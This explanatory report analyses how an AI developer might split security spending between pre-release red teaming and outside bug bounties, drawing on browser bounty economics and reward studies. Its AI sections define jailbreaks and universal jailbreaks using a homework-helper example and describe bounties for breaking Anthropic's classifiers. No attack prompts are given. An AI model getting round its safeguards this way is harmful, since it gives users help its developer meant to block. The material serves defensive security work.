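# Dividing an AI developer's security budget between internal testing before release and outside bug bounties

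## Internal testing, bug bounties and AI safeguards

A software company can pay its own staff to look for security flaws before a product is released, or offer rewards to outsiders who find and report them. Large vendors commonly do both and must decide how much to spend on each. AI developers now face the same decision about a different kind of flaw, one that lets people get help from a model that the developer meant it to refuse. Testing before release may stop a flaw from ever reaching users. Outside rewards are paid only when someone finds a flaw, though often after the product has been in use for months. An AI developer has to decide how to divide a fixed sum between the two, and how far experience with software flaws can guide that choice.

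### Testing before release

Internal pre-release testing is the work that a developer does, or contracts for, to find flaws before a product reaches users. In code review, an engineer other than the author reads each change before it is added to the product, looking for mistakes that an attacker could use. Automated tools can check more code than a human reader. Some scan source code for patterns that have caused flaws before. Others, called fuzzers, feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and record which ones make it crash, since a crash often points to a flaw that could let an attacker take control. Google runs its own fuzzers on its Chrome browser. Under its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a flaw that an outsider finds by fuzzing code less than seven days old is very unlikely to earn money, because Google's fuzzers have probably found it already.

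Some companies also keep an in-house attack team for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in the ways an attacker would want. Others hire a specialist firm for a penetration test, in which it attacks the product for an agreed period and reports what it found. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a related arrangement in November 2026. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* describes a security "sprint" in which researchers from an outside company, Cathedral Systems, work with OpenAI's staff to look for vulnerabilities and test its defences. Testers miss flaws under any of these arrangements, and a flaw still in the product at release is called a residual vulnerability.

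An AI developer needs all of this because a chatbot is also a website with accounts and passwords. OpenAI's example of a critical flaw, according to Clubic, is one that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with a single click, which is an ordinary software bug. The newer problem concerns safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs.

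A developer might build a homework helper for schoolchildren that must never give away quiz answers. The developer has trained the model to decline requests for them, and a separate filter blocks any reply that contains one. A pupil who finds a wording that gets the answer to one question has found a jailbreak, which is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. If the same wording gets every answer in every subject, it is a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests. The distinction matters for spending because one leaked answer does little harm, while a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards nearly useless against anyone who learns it.

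Testing a safeguard before release mostly means red teaming. Staff and contracted specialists make requests the model should refuse, across many subjects and phrasings, and test the filters both alone and together with the model's own refusals. Someone then has to judge the replies. A software crash is easy to recognize, but it can take a subject expert to decide whether an answer would really help a person do harm, and experts may disagree.

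### The life of a bounty report

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Vendors also call it a vulnerability reward program, or VRP. A private bounty is open only to researchers whom the vendor has invited or vetted.

On April 22, 2025, a researcher known as "Micky" reported a flaw in Chrome to Google. The flaw allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Micky's working demonstration opened the calculator app on the target machine and succeeded 70 to 80% of the time, according to Kovacs (2025) in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*.

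That demonstration mattered because only the first *actionable* report of a flaw, one detailed enough for Google to reproduce the problem, can earn a reward, according to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. A vague earlier report does not count as the first. Rediscovery, the independent finding of a flaw that someone else has already reported, normally earns nothing, although Google may split a reward if its engineers used the later report to fix the problem. Google also does not pay if one of its internal fuzzers finds the same flaw within 48 hours of a report, because it then treats the flaw as known.

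The next step is triage, which means checking reports for validity, duplication and severity before anyone fixes anything. Many companies run their bounties through HackerOne, a platform that also sells triage as a service. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that ends as "resolved" adds seven points to the researcher's reputation, one without a valid, reproducible problem subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten. The "informative" label is for reports that are correct but call for no action, often because the company has accepted the risk. At the code-hosting company GitLab, staff pick out the most urgent reports first and then close the duplicates and invalid ones, according to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* gives two to four business days for triage, but HackerOne presents its timings as placeholders, so they are weak evidence of how long researchers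 wait.

Google fixed Micky's flaw in a Chrome update released on May 14 (Canadian Cyber Centre, *Google Chrome security advisory (AV25-274)*, 2025), 22 days after the report. During those days the flaw was still on users' machines, and an attacker who found it independently could have used it. A flaw's exposure share is the part of its total expected harm that occurs after release and before a fix takes effect. Testing before release can eliminate that harm for the flaws it catches, while a bounty on a released product can only end it sooner.

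Google had not decided the reward when it shipped the fix. The release note, which Gentoo (2025), a Linux project, copied into its bug tracker, lists the reward as "TBD". Chrome's reward panel reviews reports after the fix, and in this case it awarded $250,000, its maximum for a sandbox escape. Other vendors may pay sooner. HackerOne's guide places the award before the fix in its timeline but further down describes payment as typically coming after resolution, so there seems to be no single rule.

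Chrome bug reports normally become public 14 weeks after the fix enters the browser's main code. *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward* (Paganini, 2025) covered the case on August 11, 89 days after the update. This was slightly less than 14 weeks, presumably because the fix entered the main code some days before the update shipped. HackerOne lets its customers rule out disclosure altogether, whereas Google is expanding it. Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google's wider bounty will automatically publish reports submitted from December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix.

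### From Netscape to today's vendor programs

Bug bounties are about as old as the commercial web browser. Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995) reported on October 11 that Netscape was offering a "Bugs Bounty" on test versions of Netscape Navigator 2.0. The first person to report a severe security bug could win up to $1,000, and lesser finds earned merchandise. A Netscape spokesperson believed it was the first contest of its kind. Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (2021) mentions a similar, earlier magazine advertisement that attracted few imitators. It says bounties only took off nine years after Netscape's, when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for critical bugs.

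Google started its bug bounty program in 2010. By 2025 it was paying more than $17 million a year to over 700 researchers, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and had a separate bounty for AI products. Microsoft (2025) reported paying $17 million to 344 researchers. In the following year, which ended in June 2026, it paid over $20 million to 562 researchers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*.

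Changes to bug bounties have been less orderly over the past year. OpenAI raised its rewards sharply in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the new maximum for exceptional critical findings, though the figure is OpenAI's worked example, not a sum it has paid. The open-source project curl closed its bounty in January 2026, and Google stopped taking one category of open-source reports on October 1. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) quotes Google as citing a surge of automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid. GitHub reorganised its program. *Next chapter* (Cassell, 2026) announced the change in July as a way to give researchers a better experience, and *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes the result as one public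 bounty and one private.

### Who searches, and when

Who searches for flaws and when they search are separate choices. Vendors have tried internal testing and bug bounties both before and after release.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff and contractors** | Google's fuzzers run on new Chrome code | Google's AI agents search code that has held flaws for years |
| **Outsiders** | Anthropic's May 2025 bounty on an unreleased filter system | Google's bounty on the Chrome that people already use |

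Contractors are in the same row as staff because the developer chooses them and directs their work. Both can keep searching after release. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google's AI agents found vulnerabilities that had been in code for years, with no outside hunter involved.

Using outsiders before release is the remaining combination, and it is the least familiar and probably the most interesting for AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had spent several months stress-testing a stricter set of protections. In May 2025 it invited outside researchers to attack one part of that set, an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers (Anthropic, 2025). These filters follow a written list of what content is and isn't allowed, and here they focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants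 tested them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak and kept the program invite-only so that it could give timely feedback. The program ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new private bounty on Claude Opus 4. By then it was also using outsiders to watch for flaws already in circulation, by accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums.

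When to search for flaws and who should do it are separate budget decisions. Searching before release spares users exposure to flaws, whether staff or outsiders do the work, and outsiders add different habits and skills at any stage. If outsiders find flaws that staff overlook, that is a reason to pay them, but not in itself a reason to wait until release. A private bounty can bring some of them in earlier, but the vendor has to share an unfinished product, fewer people take part, and they may have only days or weeks, while a public bounty can run for years.

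The division between the columns is also less clear than it looks in a table. Netscape's 1995 bounty covered a beta that anyone with the right computer could download, so outsiders were searching for bugs before the final release but after the public had the software. Google similarly pays for flaws in Chrome's early Dev and Beta channels to catch them before they reach users of the Stable version.

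### Salaries and rewards

Staff and bounty hunters also cost money in different ways. A tester's salary is a fixed cost, which the company owes however many flaws the tester finds. For example, if a tester costs $200,000 a year, finding twenty flaws costs an average of $10,000 each, and finding five costs $40,000 each. With a bounty of $10,000 per flaw, the company pays $200,000 in rewards for twenty valid reports, $50,000 for five, and nothing if there are none. The marginal cost of a bounty finding, meaning the cost of one more, is the reward plus the cost of handling the report. For a salaried tester, the marginal cost is harder to estimate because it depends on how many more hours the next flaw would take to find.

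Bounties pay only for results, so the hunter bears the risk of a fruitless search. Sridhar and Ng (2021) describe bounty hunters as part of the gig economy, which fits what Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found at Chrome and Firefox in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*. Most people who received a reward had received only one, and hunting typically paid less than a full-time job.

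A bounty still has fixed costs, because salaried staff have to read the reports. Duplicates and mistaken reports earn no reward but still take time to triage, and Google now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne has responded by enlarging its triage team, checking researchers' identities before they submit, and letting AI agents close the clearest cases of spam and duplication. Rewards are also harder to forecast than a payroll. Netscape set no limit on the number of winners, and a vendor with an uncapped bounty owes more in years when its product turns out to be less secure than it thought.

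When a bug bounty produces no reports, the developer pays no rewards but has difficulty interpreting the result. If nobody had broken Anthropic's filters in May 2025, the company would have had to guess whether the filters were strong or the invited researchers had spent their time elsewhere. A manager of salaried testers who find nothing at least knows roughly how many hours they spent looking.

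## What a vulnerability costs to find by salary and by bounty

The best-known evidence that bounties are cheap comes from two web browsers. Finifter and colleagues studied three years of rewards and found that Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties, or roughly $1,160 per flaw, while Mozilla had paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties, or roughly $3,000 per flaw. Bounty hunters reported 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories, the public notices of what an update fixes, and 24% of those in Firefox's.

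Some press reports, including SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* and SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013), misprint the number of Firefox bounties as 109 instead of 190, which would raise the cost per flaw to about $5,200. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw at the time, so the $570,000 total matches 190 bounties.

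Google paid by severity. Most Chrome rewards were $500 or $1,000, although the maximum was $30,000, according to Help Net Security's *Bug bounties are cheaper than hiring full-time bug hunters*.

### A bounty for the price of an employee

Chrome's bounty cost an average of $485 a day and Firefox's $658. Finifter and colleagues compared this with the cost of a developer on a browser security team, which they put at about $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary and another 50% for overhead. So each vendor got about a quarter of its published vulnerabilities for roughly the cost of one employee. The $500 looks slightly high, because $150,000 over 365 days is $411 a day. At that rate, Chrome's bounty cost as much as about 1.2 employees and Firefox's about 1.6, which doesn't change the comparison much.

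The most prolific security researcher inside Google found 263 flaws, according to SecurityWeek, while the bounty produced 371 in stable releases of Chrome for about $400,000. If that researcher cost $150,000 a year for three years, each find cost about $1,700, against about $1,080 for the bounty. Help Net Security reports the study's overall estimate that bounties are 2 to 100 times more cost-effective than hiring experts. The bounty's advantage over Google's top researcher was about 1.6 times, just below that range, and the upper end presumably describes employees who find very little. A vendor can't be sure in advance how many flaws a new employee will find, but it can recruit successful bounty hunters, and Google and Mozilla had each hired at least three.

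A rough calculation also suggests that the bounty cost less per vulnerability. If staff found all of the other 72% of Chrome's published vulnerabilities, they found about 2.6 for every one found through the bounty. Their average find was cheaper only if Google spent less than 2.6 times the cost of the bounty on them, which would pay for about three employees. Chrome's security team was presumably larger than that.

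Browsers are unusual products, though. Finifter and colleagues expected bounties to work better for high-profile software, and to be less useful to a vendor that loses little from a security incident. Walshe and Simpson (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, studied a much wider group with data collected from December 2018 to January 2019. They put the average cost of the 212 programs listed on HackerOne at $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year. They compared this with $65,133 for hiring a London software engineer, which combines an average salary of $51,708 with the one-off cost of recruitment. They concluded that a bounty program costs less than two extra engineers.

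The 95% confidence interval for the daily cost runs from $126 to $334, or about $46,000 to $122,000 a year. The average program might cost more or less than one such engineer, but even the top of the range is less than the cost of two. The salary assumed for the engineer affects the comparison at least as much. Walshe and Simpson used London salaries and calculated that the Chrome and Firefox bounties would pay for three or four engineers, whereas Finifter and colleagues had calculated roughly one.

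Walshe and Simpson's figures also give very different costs per flaw. An average program received 156 valid reports a year, so $84,000 comes to about $540 each. They also list average payments by severity for 3,000 recently disclosed reports, from $225 for a low-severity flaw to $7,924 for a critical one. Weighted by how common each severity was, those payments average about $1,500. The disclosed reports probably come disproportionately from programs that pay well.

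The salary figure is not a cost per flaw, because Walshe and Simpson had no data on how many flaws an engineer finds. They acknowledge that this limits the comparison. An average software engineer may find few vulnerabilities and may introduce some.

### What the comparison leaves out

The bounty costs in these studies include rewards but not triage, so a manager who used them to justify moving money from staff to bounties would be underestimating what bounties cost. If Google had needed one full-time employee to read the reports, at the study's figure of $500 a day, the cost of Chrome's bounty would have risen from about $1,160 per flaw to about $2,350.

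Staff can have a lot of reports to read for each useful one, since most reports to Google lead to no bug that a product team has to fix. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) now requires a simple, reproducible test case for payment, partly to reduce the time staff spend on theoretical concerns.

Someone also has to repair the flaw, whoever finds it, so leaving out the cost of repair doesn't favour bounties in the same way. But a salaried researcher can help with the repair and do other useful work. Finifter and colleagues found that Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities than Chrome and attributed this to the browsers' architecture. Engineers who design a product so that its flaws do less damage may be worth a great deal, but a measure of cost per flaw found doesn't count that work.

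Bounty figures also leave out the time hunters spend on searches that find nothing, because the vendor doesn't pay for it. Finifter and colleagues compared Chrome's rewards to a lottery, in which a large top prize attracts enough people even though the expected return is small, or negative for those who never find a flaw. The vendor saves money only as long as hunters accept those odds, and the best hunters can take a job or work on another company's bounty. A vendor that moved most of its testing budget into rewards would depend on a price it doesn't control.

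Security advisories list flaws in products that people already use, so the count leaves out flaws that staff remove before release. This is probably the omission that matters most for the split. According to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020), when a code change introduces an obvious new problem, several internal systems often catch it at once, including fuzzers and crash reports from Nightly, the daily test version of Firefox. Bounty hunters running their own fuzzers on Nightly sometimes catch it too, so Mozilla introduced a four-day grace period to avoid paying for flaws its own systems were about to find.

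In the earlier calculation, the Chrome bounty looked cheaper per flaw than an internal team of more than three employees. If that team had also removed two flaws before release for every one that reached an advisory, its cost per flaw would fall by two-thirds. The advisory counts can't show whether it did. The flaws also may not be interchangeable, since *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) reports that outsiders and internal teams find significantly different types.

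### The cost of one more report

Even a complete cost per flaw would be an average, but a manager deciding where to spend the next $200,000 needs the marginal cost. Suppose ten testers at $200,000 each find 200 flaws a year, and an eleventh would raise the total to 206. The average flaw costs $10,000, but each of the extra six would cost about $33,000. The marginal cost can also exceed the average with bounties, because a vendor that raises its rewards to attract more reports also pays the higher rate for reports it would have received anyway.

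Google raised the rewards in its main bounty in July 2024, after more than a decade without substantial changes. The maximum for flaws in the most sensitive systems (Tier 0) went from $31,337 to $101,010, while Tier 3 rewards stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), all affiliated with Google Research, used Google's internal records to study the effects.

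The study compared the eighteen months before the rise in rewards with the first six months after it. The sample excluded duplicates, bugs that reviewers had not classified as vulnerabilities, and anything from special grants or live events, which left 957 bugs from 487 researchers. The comparison group was 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two Google bounties whose posted rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's services and one for open-source software.

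In the bounty with higher rewards, the number of vulnerabilities found rose from 35.38 to 48.33 a month. Those of high or critical severity rose from 9.88 to 15.33 a month, and the average payment for them rose from $2,292 to $7,558. Google's monthly spending on these serious flaws therefore rose from about $22,600 to about $115,900. The extra $93,200 or so a month came with 5.45 more serious reports, or about $17,100 for each additional report.

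Each additional report cost Google about $17,100, more than twice the new average payment of $7,558 and over seven times the old one. More than half of the extra money, about $52,000 a month, went to higher pay for the 9.88 monthly reports Google was already getting. A tester who costs $200,000 a year would have to find about 27 serious flaws in that time to match the new average payment, but only about 12 to match $17,100.

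The response to pay differed a lot between categories of bug. Wang and colleagues measured it as an elasticity, the percentage change in bugs found divided by the percentage change in average pay. An elasticity of 1 means the number of bugs found doubles when pay doubles. The categories below overlap. "High merit" means reviewers marked a report as exceptionally good.

| Kind of bug | Extra finds per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
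|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 12.94 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.45 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 3.17 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | 3.00 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

These elasticities determine the cost of an extra report. If R₀ and R₁ are the average payments before and after the rise, and η is the elasticity, then:

cost of each extra report = R₁ + R₀/η

The first term is what the vendor pays for the new report, and the second is the extra it pays for existing reports, divided among the new ones. For serious flaws this gives $7,558 + $2,292/0.24, or about $17,100 again. If we treat the average payments as exact, the interval for η gives a range of about $11,500 to $36,200.

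The cost is about $16,800 for high-merit reports, only 29% above their new average of $13,017. For all bugs together, it is about $11,500, nearly three times the average of $4,175. So higher rewards seem to have been better value for exceptional reports than for reports in general, which makes sense if hunters were already finding most of the easy flaws they could.

The Tier 0 result is striking but depends on very few bugs. The changes Wang and colleagues report imply about six in the eighteen months before the rise and about twenty in the six months after, which is why the interval is so wide. Google also redrew the categories in its reward table when it raised the amounts, which might have affected how reviewers sorted some bugs.

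### How far to trust the $17,100

The $17,100 figure is correct only if the higher rewards caused all of the extra serious reports. Wang and colleagues tested this by fitting one trend to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measuring the jump between them. For Tier 0 they found a jump of 2.34 bugs a month (p = 0.028), which they call the closest thing they have to causal evidence. For serious flaws the estimated jump was 6.33, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.418). If the rewards caused only half of the observed increase, each extra serious report cost about $31,900.

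Other changes could have contributed. In October 2024 Google moved its cloud products into a separate bounty, which Wang and colleagues counted together with the original one, and the publicity may have attracted reports. When they removed all cloud bugs, leaving 500, high-merit and Tier 0 finds still rose, but the increase in total finds disappeared. They also could not rule out changes in other buyers' offers or in how many flaws there were to find.

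The bounties with unchanged rewards are a useful but imperfect check. Their finds rose by 11%, which was not statistically significant. Their average payment rose by 76% even though the posted rewards stayed the same, so a change in the mix of bugs can move average pay a lot. The mix probably affected average pay in the main bounty too, where Tier 0 bugs became a larger share of the total. So Google spent some of the extra money on better reports, and $17,100 may overstate the cost of one more report of the same quality.

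Six months is also a short time to measure the benefit, since hard flaws can take months to find and some of the benefit may have come later. But discoveries of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later in 2025, possibly because hunters had already found many of them. The later figures are hard to interpret because AI tools and new rewards elsewhere had changed the market by then.

The extra finds came from a small group of unusually productive new researchers and from established researchers who shifted towards more valuable targets. The number of new researchers each month stayed about the same. Tier 2 bugs fell by about half as a share of the total. A vendor that wants more serious reports may welcome this shift, particularly as medium-value reports also take time to triage. Higher rewards may attract only a limited number of skilled hunters, especially if other companies raise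 theirs too.

Walshe and Simpson had found that differences in average bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in the number of reports between HackerOne programs. But those programs differed in size, age and difficulty, so the comparison gives little evidence of what happens when one of them raises its rewards. The finding is also compatible with Google's results, where higher rewards had a weak effect on total finds and a strong effect on the best reports.

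Walshe and Simpson also found that most programs received reports at a fairly constant rate after an early surge, which suggests that keeping a bounty open for another year may cost about as much per report as the year before. The steep marginal cost at Google comes from trying to get more reports by paying more for each.

A developer can also expand a bounty by widening its scope, which needn't raise the price of reports it already covers. Microsoft began paying for flaws in some third-party and open-source software that its bounties had not covered. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bounty bug program* says that this brought in more than 300 additional reports for more than $800,000 in rewards, or very roughly $2,700 per report. Across all its bounties, Microsoft paid an average of about $7,900 for each of 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, based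 on totals in eSecurity Planet. Hunters may find the easy flaws in newly covered software first, so the average reward might rise later.

A vendor can also pay for concentrated effort. Google held four invitation-only hacking events in 2025, which together produced about 384 reports and $2.9 million in rewards, or around $7,700 per report before travel and staff time. The average per event ranged from about $4,900 in Las Vegas to $12,300 at an event on cloud products. The marginal cost of bounties therefore depends on whether the next dollar goes to higher rewards, a wider scope or a special event.

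### Current payouts and unpublished budgets

Google paid over $3.7 million for Chrome vulnerabilities in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*, compared with about $580,000 in total over the three years covered by Finifter and colleagues' Chrome and Firefox study. The 2025 payments would cover about 25 employees at the $150,000 a year they assumed, or about 12 at twice that pay.

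The table gives recent totals for three large vendors. The exact Google figures are from heise online's *Google* and agree with the rounded figures Google published.

| Vendor and period | Rewards paid | Researchers paid | Average per researcher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google, 2024 | $11.8 million | 660 | $17,900 |
| Google, 2025 | $17.1 million | 747 | $22,900 |
| Microsoft, July 2024 to June 2025 | $17 million | 344 | $49,400 |
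| Microsoft, July 2025 to June 2026 | over $20 million | 562 | about $36,000 |
| Apple, 2020 to October 2025 | over $35 million | over 800 | about $44,000 |

Google's rewards grew by 45% in a year while the number of researchers it paid grew by 13%, so its average payment per researcher rose. Microsoft paid many more researchers, but its average per researcher fell. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* gives a count of 1,469 eligible reports for the earlier year. If that count is right, Microsoft's average payment per eligible report also fell, from about $11,600 to $7,900. The wider scope of Microsoft's program makes the two years hard to compare.

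Apple's total covers almost six years, so its average per researcher isn't an annual income. Apple had earlier reported paying nearly $20 million in the first two and a half years, with an average of $40,000 for flaws in its products. It has since paid roughly $15 million over a somewhat longer period, so its spending seems to have slowed. Apple says its defences have made working attacks much harder to develop. In October 2025 it doubled its top reward to $2 million, and bonuses, including one for flaws in beta software, can raise a single payment above $5 million.

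Neither Google nor Apple gives a figure for internal testing alongside these totals, so outsiders can't tell what share of either company's testing budget goes to bounties, or whether higher rewards have meant less spending on staff. They also can't calculate what an internally found flaw costs. Finifter and colleagues had to assume a salary, and Walshe and Simpson used a London average, so the employee cost in both comparisons is an estimate.

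A published budget would help only if the vendor also disclosed how many flaws its staff found before release, how serious they were and how long the search took. The developer can keep those records. If the last four weeks of testing on a product cost $60,000 and turned up three serious flaws, each cost an average of $20,000 to find. The developer can compare that with the cost of attracting another serious report from outside.

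## Whether outside researchers find what internal teams miss

Comparing what it costs for staff or outsiders to find one more flaw assumes that the flaws they find are worth about the same. If outsiders find flaws that staff would have missed, a bounty may be worth the money even when each report costs more. People who study bounties sometimes call inside and outside testers "complements" for this reason, but the word covers two different claims.

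One claim is only that outsiders find different flaws from staff. The other is that bounties and internal testing are economic complements, meaning that spending more on one raises the value of the other. If it lowered that value, they would be substitutes. Finding different flaws is a reason to fund both, while complementarity would be a reason to increase both together. In that case, a manager who cut the bounty should also expect the internal team to become less productive.

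Suppose staff working alone would find 40 flaws in a product, and a bounty alone would bring in 30.

| | Staff alone | Bounty alone | Both | Added by the bounty when staff are also working |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No flaws in common | 40 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Ten flaws in common | 40 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| No flaws in common, and the reports help staff find six more | 40 | 30 | 76 | 36 |

When internal testers and outside researchers find no flaws in common, the bounty adds 30 flaws to the total whether or not the company employs any testers, so spending on one doesn't affect the value of the other. When their findings overlap, the two are substitutes, because each finds some flaws the other would have found anyway. They are complements only when outside reports make staff better at their own work, which doesn't follow from the difference in coverage.

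### Who reported what in Chromium and Firefox

Soodeh Atefi and four colleagues tested the coverage claim in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They collected security reports on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. The Chromium reports run from September 2008 to September 2022, and the Firefox reports start in January 2012.

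The study first sorted Chromium reports by email address, counting those from Google and Chromium addresses as internal, along with those from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system. Because Google sometimes files a report on behalf of an outsider who contacted it privately, the study also searched the comments for phrases such as "thanks to" and "credits to". It identified the real reporter for 98% of the valid external reports. For Firefox, it found about 650 reports that looked internal at first but came from outsiders. These made up about a third of the final external total, so a less careful count could have badly understated how many reports came from outside.

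| | Chromium, internal | Chromium, external | Firefox, internal | Firefox, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports** | 13,137 | 12,221 | 4,229 | 1,837 |
| **Share affecting stable releases** | 50.1% | 78.9% | 45.9% | 57.8% |
| **Most common weakness** | Out-of-bounds memory access | Use of memory after its release | Out-of-bounds memory access | Out-of-bounds memory access |
| **Most common component** | Blink | Blink | JavaScript compiler | Page structure and HTML |

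Outsiders filed 48% of the 25,358 Chromium reports and 30% of the 6,066 Firefox reports. The totals include duplicates, so these percentages aren't shares of distinct flaws. In both browsers, critical flaws formed a larger share of outsiders' reports than of internal ones. Out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for the task, made up 32.5% of Chromium's internal reports.

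Atefi and colleagues compared the two groups' reports by release channel, severity, weakness type, component and programming language. All five differed by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001) in both browsers, but with this many reports, even a small difference will pass such a test. When they looked only at stable releases, the mixes still differed, but the most visible difference in weakness type disappeared because out-of-bounds errors were now the most common weakness for both groups in Chromium as well.

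A different mix of flaw types also doesn't show that outsiders found flaws that staff missed. If outsiders report 30 use-after-free errors, and staff independently find the same 30 plus 70 out-of-bounds errors, the mixes differ even though the outsiders found nothing new.

### Whether a report prevented anything

A bug report prevents harm when an attacker would have found and used the flaw before anyone else reported it. If staff were about to find the flaw, the vendor has paid for a slightly earlier fix. If no attacker would ever have found it, the fix prevented no attacks and may even have helped attackers by showing them where to look on machines without the update.

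Nobody can directly observe whether an attacker would have found a given flaw, so Atefi and colleagues measured rediscovery, which is how often a second person independently finds the same flaw. If a second person finds it, an attacker plausibly could have too. If rediscovery almost never happened, there would be little reason to pay people to find flaws.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
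|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flaws rediscovered at least once** | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| **Different outside reporters** | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| **Average days to a fix** | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Flaws in Chromium's stable releases were about twice as likely to be rediscovered as those in development releases. But they had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters and stayed open about 6.5 times as long, so they seem to have been much harder to find for a given amount of searching. The Firefox figures are less clear, because its stable releases had more reporters but slightly quicker fixes. Atefi and colleagues conclude that testing during development removes many of the easy flaws, which is some evidence that searching before release works.

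Rediscovery was most likely in the first few days after a report, then continued at a low rate for a long time. This suggests that there is a limited pool of easy flaws, while others may stay hidden for years. One Chrome flaw that Google's own AI system found in 2026 had been in the code for more than 13 years, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). It was a sandbox escape that could have given an attacker access to local files.

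These rates probably underestimate how often someone else would have found a flaw that stayed open. Once the vendor fixes a flaw, nobody can rediscover it in the current version. Hunters may also not report a flaw if they expect that someone else has already claimed the reward. Mozilla at one point replaced its "first reporter wins" rule with one that split the bounty among everyone who reported a flaw within 72 hours of the first report. A change like that can increase the number of duplicate reports even if people find the same flaws no more often than before.

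The rates may also be out of date. Duplicates fell from 29% of Firefox reports in 2017 to 9% in 2021, although Atefi and colleagues describe most of their measures as stable over time. Google has since had far more duplicates, but total reports have grown too, so the rediscovery rate may have risen by much less.

Rediscovery rates are an unreliable measure of a bounty's value because a high rate suggests both that attackers could find the flaw and that another friendly searcher would have reported it. A report is most valuable when attackers would have found the flaw and other friendly searchers wouldn't have, and researchers can't identify such flaws from duplicate reports.

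Atefi and colleagues also identified flaws that attackers had used, 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, from a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and comments on the bug reports. All 37 of the Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of external reports and 50% of internal ones. In Firefox, the figures were 89% of exploited flaws, 58% of external reports and 46% of internal ones. On this measure, external reports resembled the exploited flaws more than internal reports did, which is unsurprising when attackers and most bug hunters both concentrate on the version that people use.

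The exploited flaws were also more severe. In Firefox, 62.5% were critical, against 25.8% of external reports. Atefi and colleagues suggest steering hunters towards the kinds of flaw that attackers use, but they acknowledge that the sample is small. It also leaves out undetected attacks and flaws that hunters reported before attackers could exploit them. The sample may therefore show where defences are still weak, but it can't show how many attacks bounties have prevented.

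### Why a new tester finds new flaws

*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) gives a theoretical reason to expect different people to find different flaws. The argument starts with a single bug, which survives t random tests with probability e^(−Et) if each test has a probability E of triggering it. Testers therefore soon find bugs that many inputs trigger, but may never find bugs that very few inputs trigger.

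In a large program with many kinds of bug, Brady and colleagues show that the chance of the next test failing is about k/t, where k is a constant. If the program began with N₀ bugs, the number left is then roughly:

N₀ − k ln t

Each doubling of the number of tests removes about the same number of bugs (0.69k) but takes twice as much work as the previous doubling. This is one way to derive the rising marginal cost of internal testing.

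The constant k depends on how much of the program the tests cover. Testers concentrate on what they know, so bugs outside that area remain. Suppose a program has two equal halves, each with k = 10, and a team has run 4,000 tests on one half but only 500 on the other. Another 4,000 tests on the familiar half would remove about 7 bugs (10 × ln 2), while 4,000 tests by a newcomer on the other half would remove about 22 (10 × ln 9). Brady and colleagues say this matches their own experience of software development, in which a new tester quickly finds important bugs after a team has reached diminishing returns.

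A company can also bring in newcomers without a bounty, by moving its testers between products or hiring a different outside firm each year. Brady and colleagues recommend having different testers work in parallel instead of one after another, because each tester then finds bugs more often.

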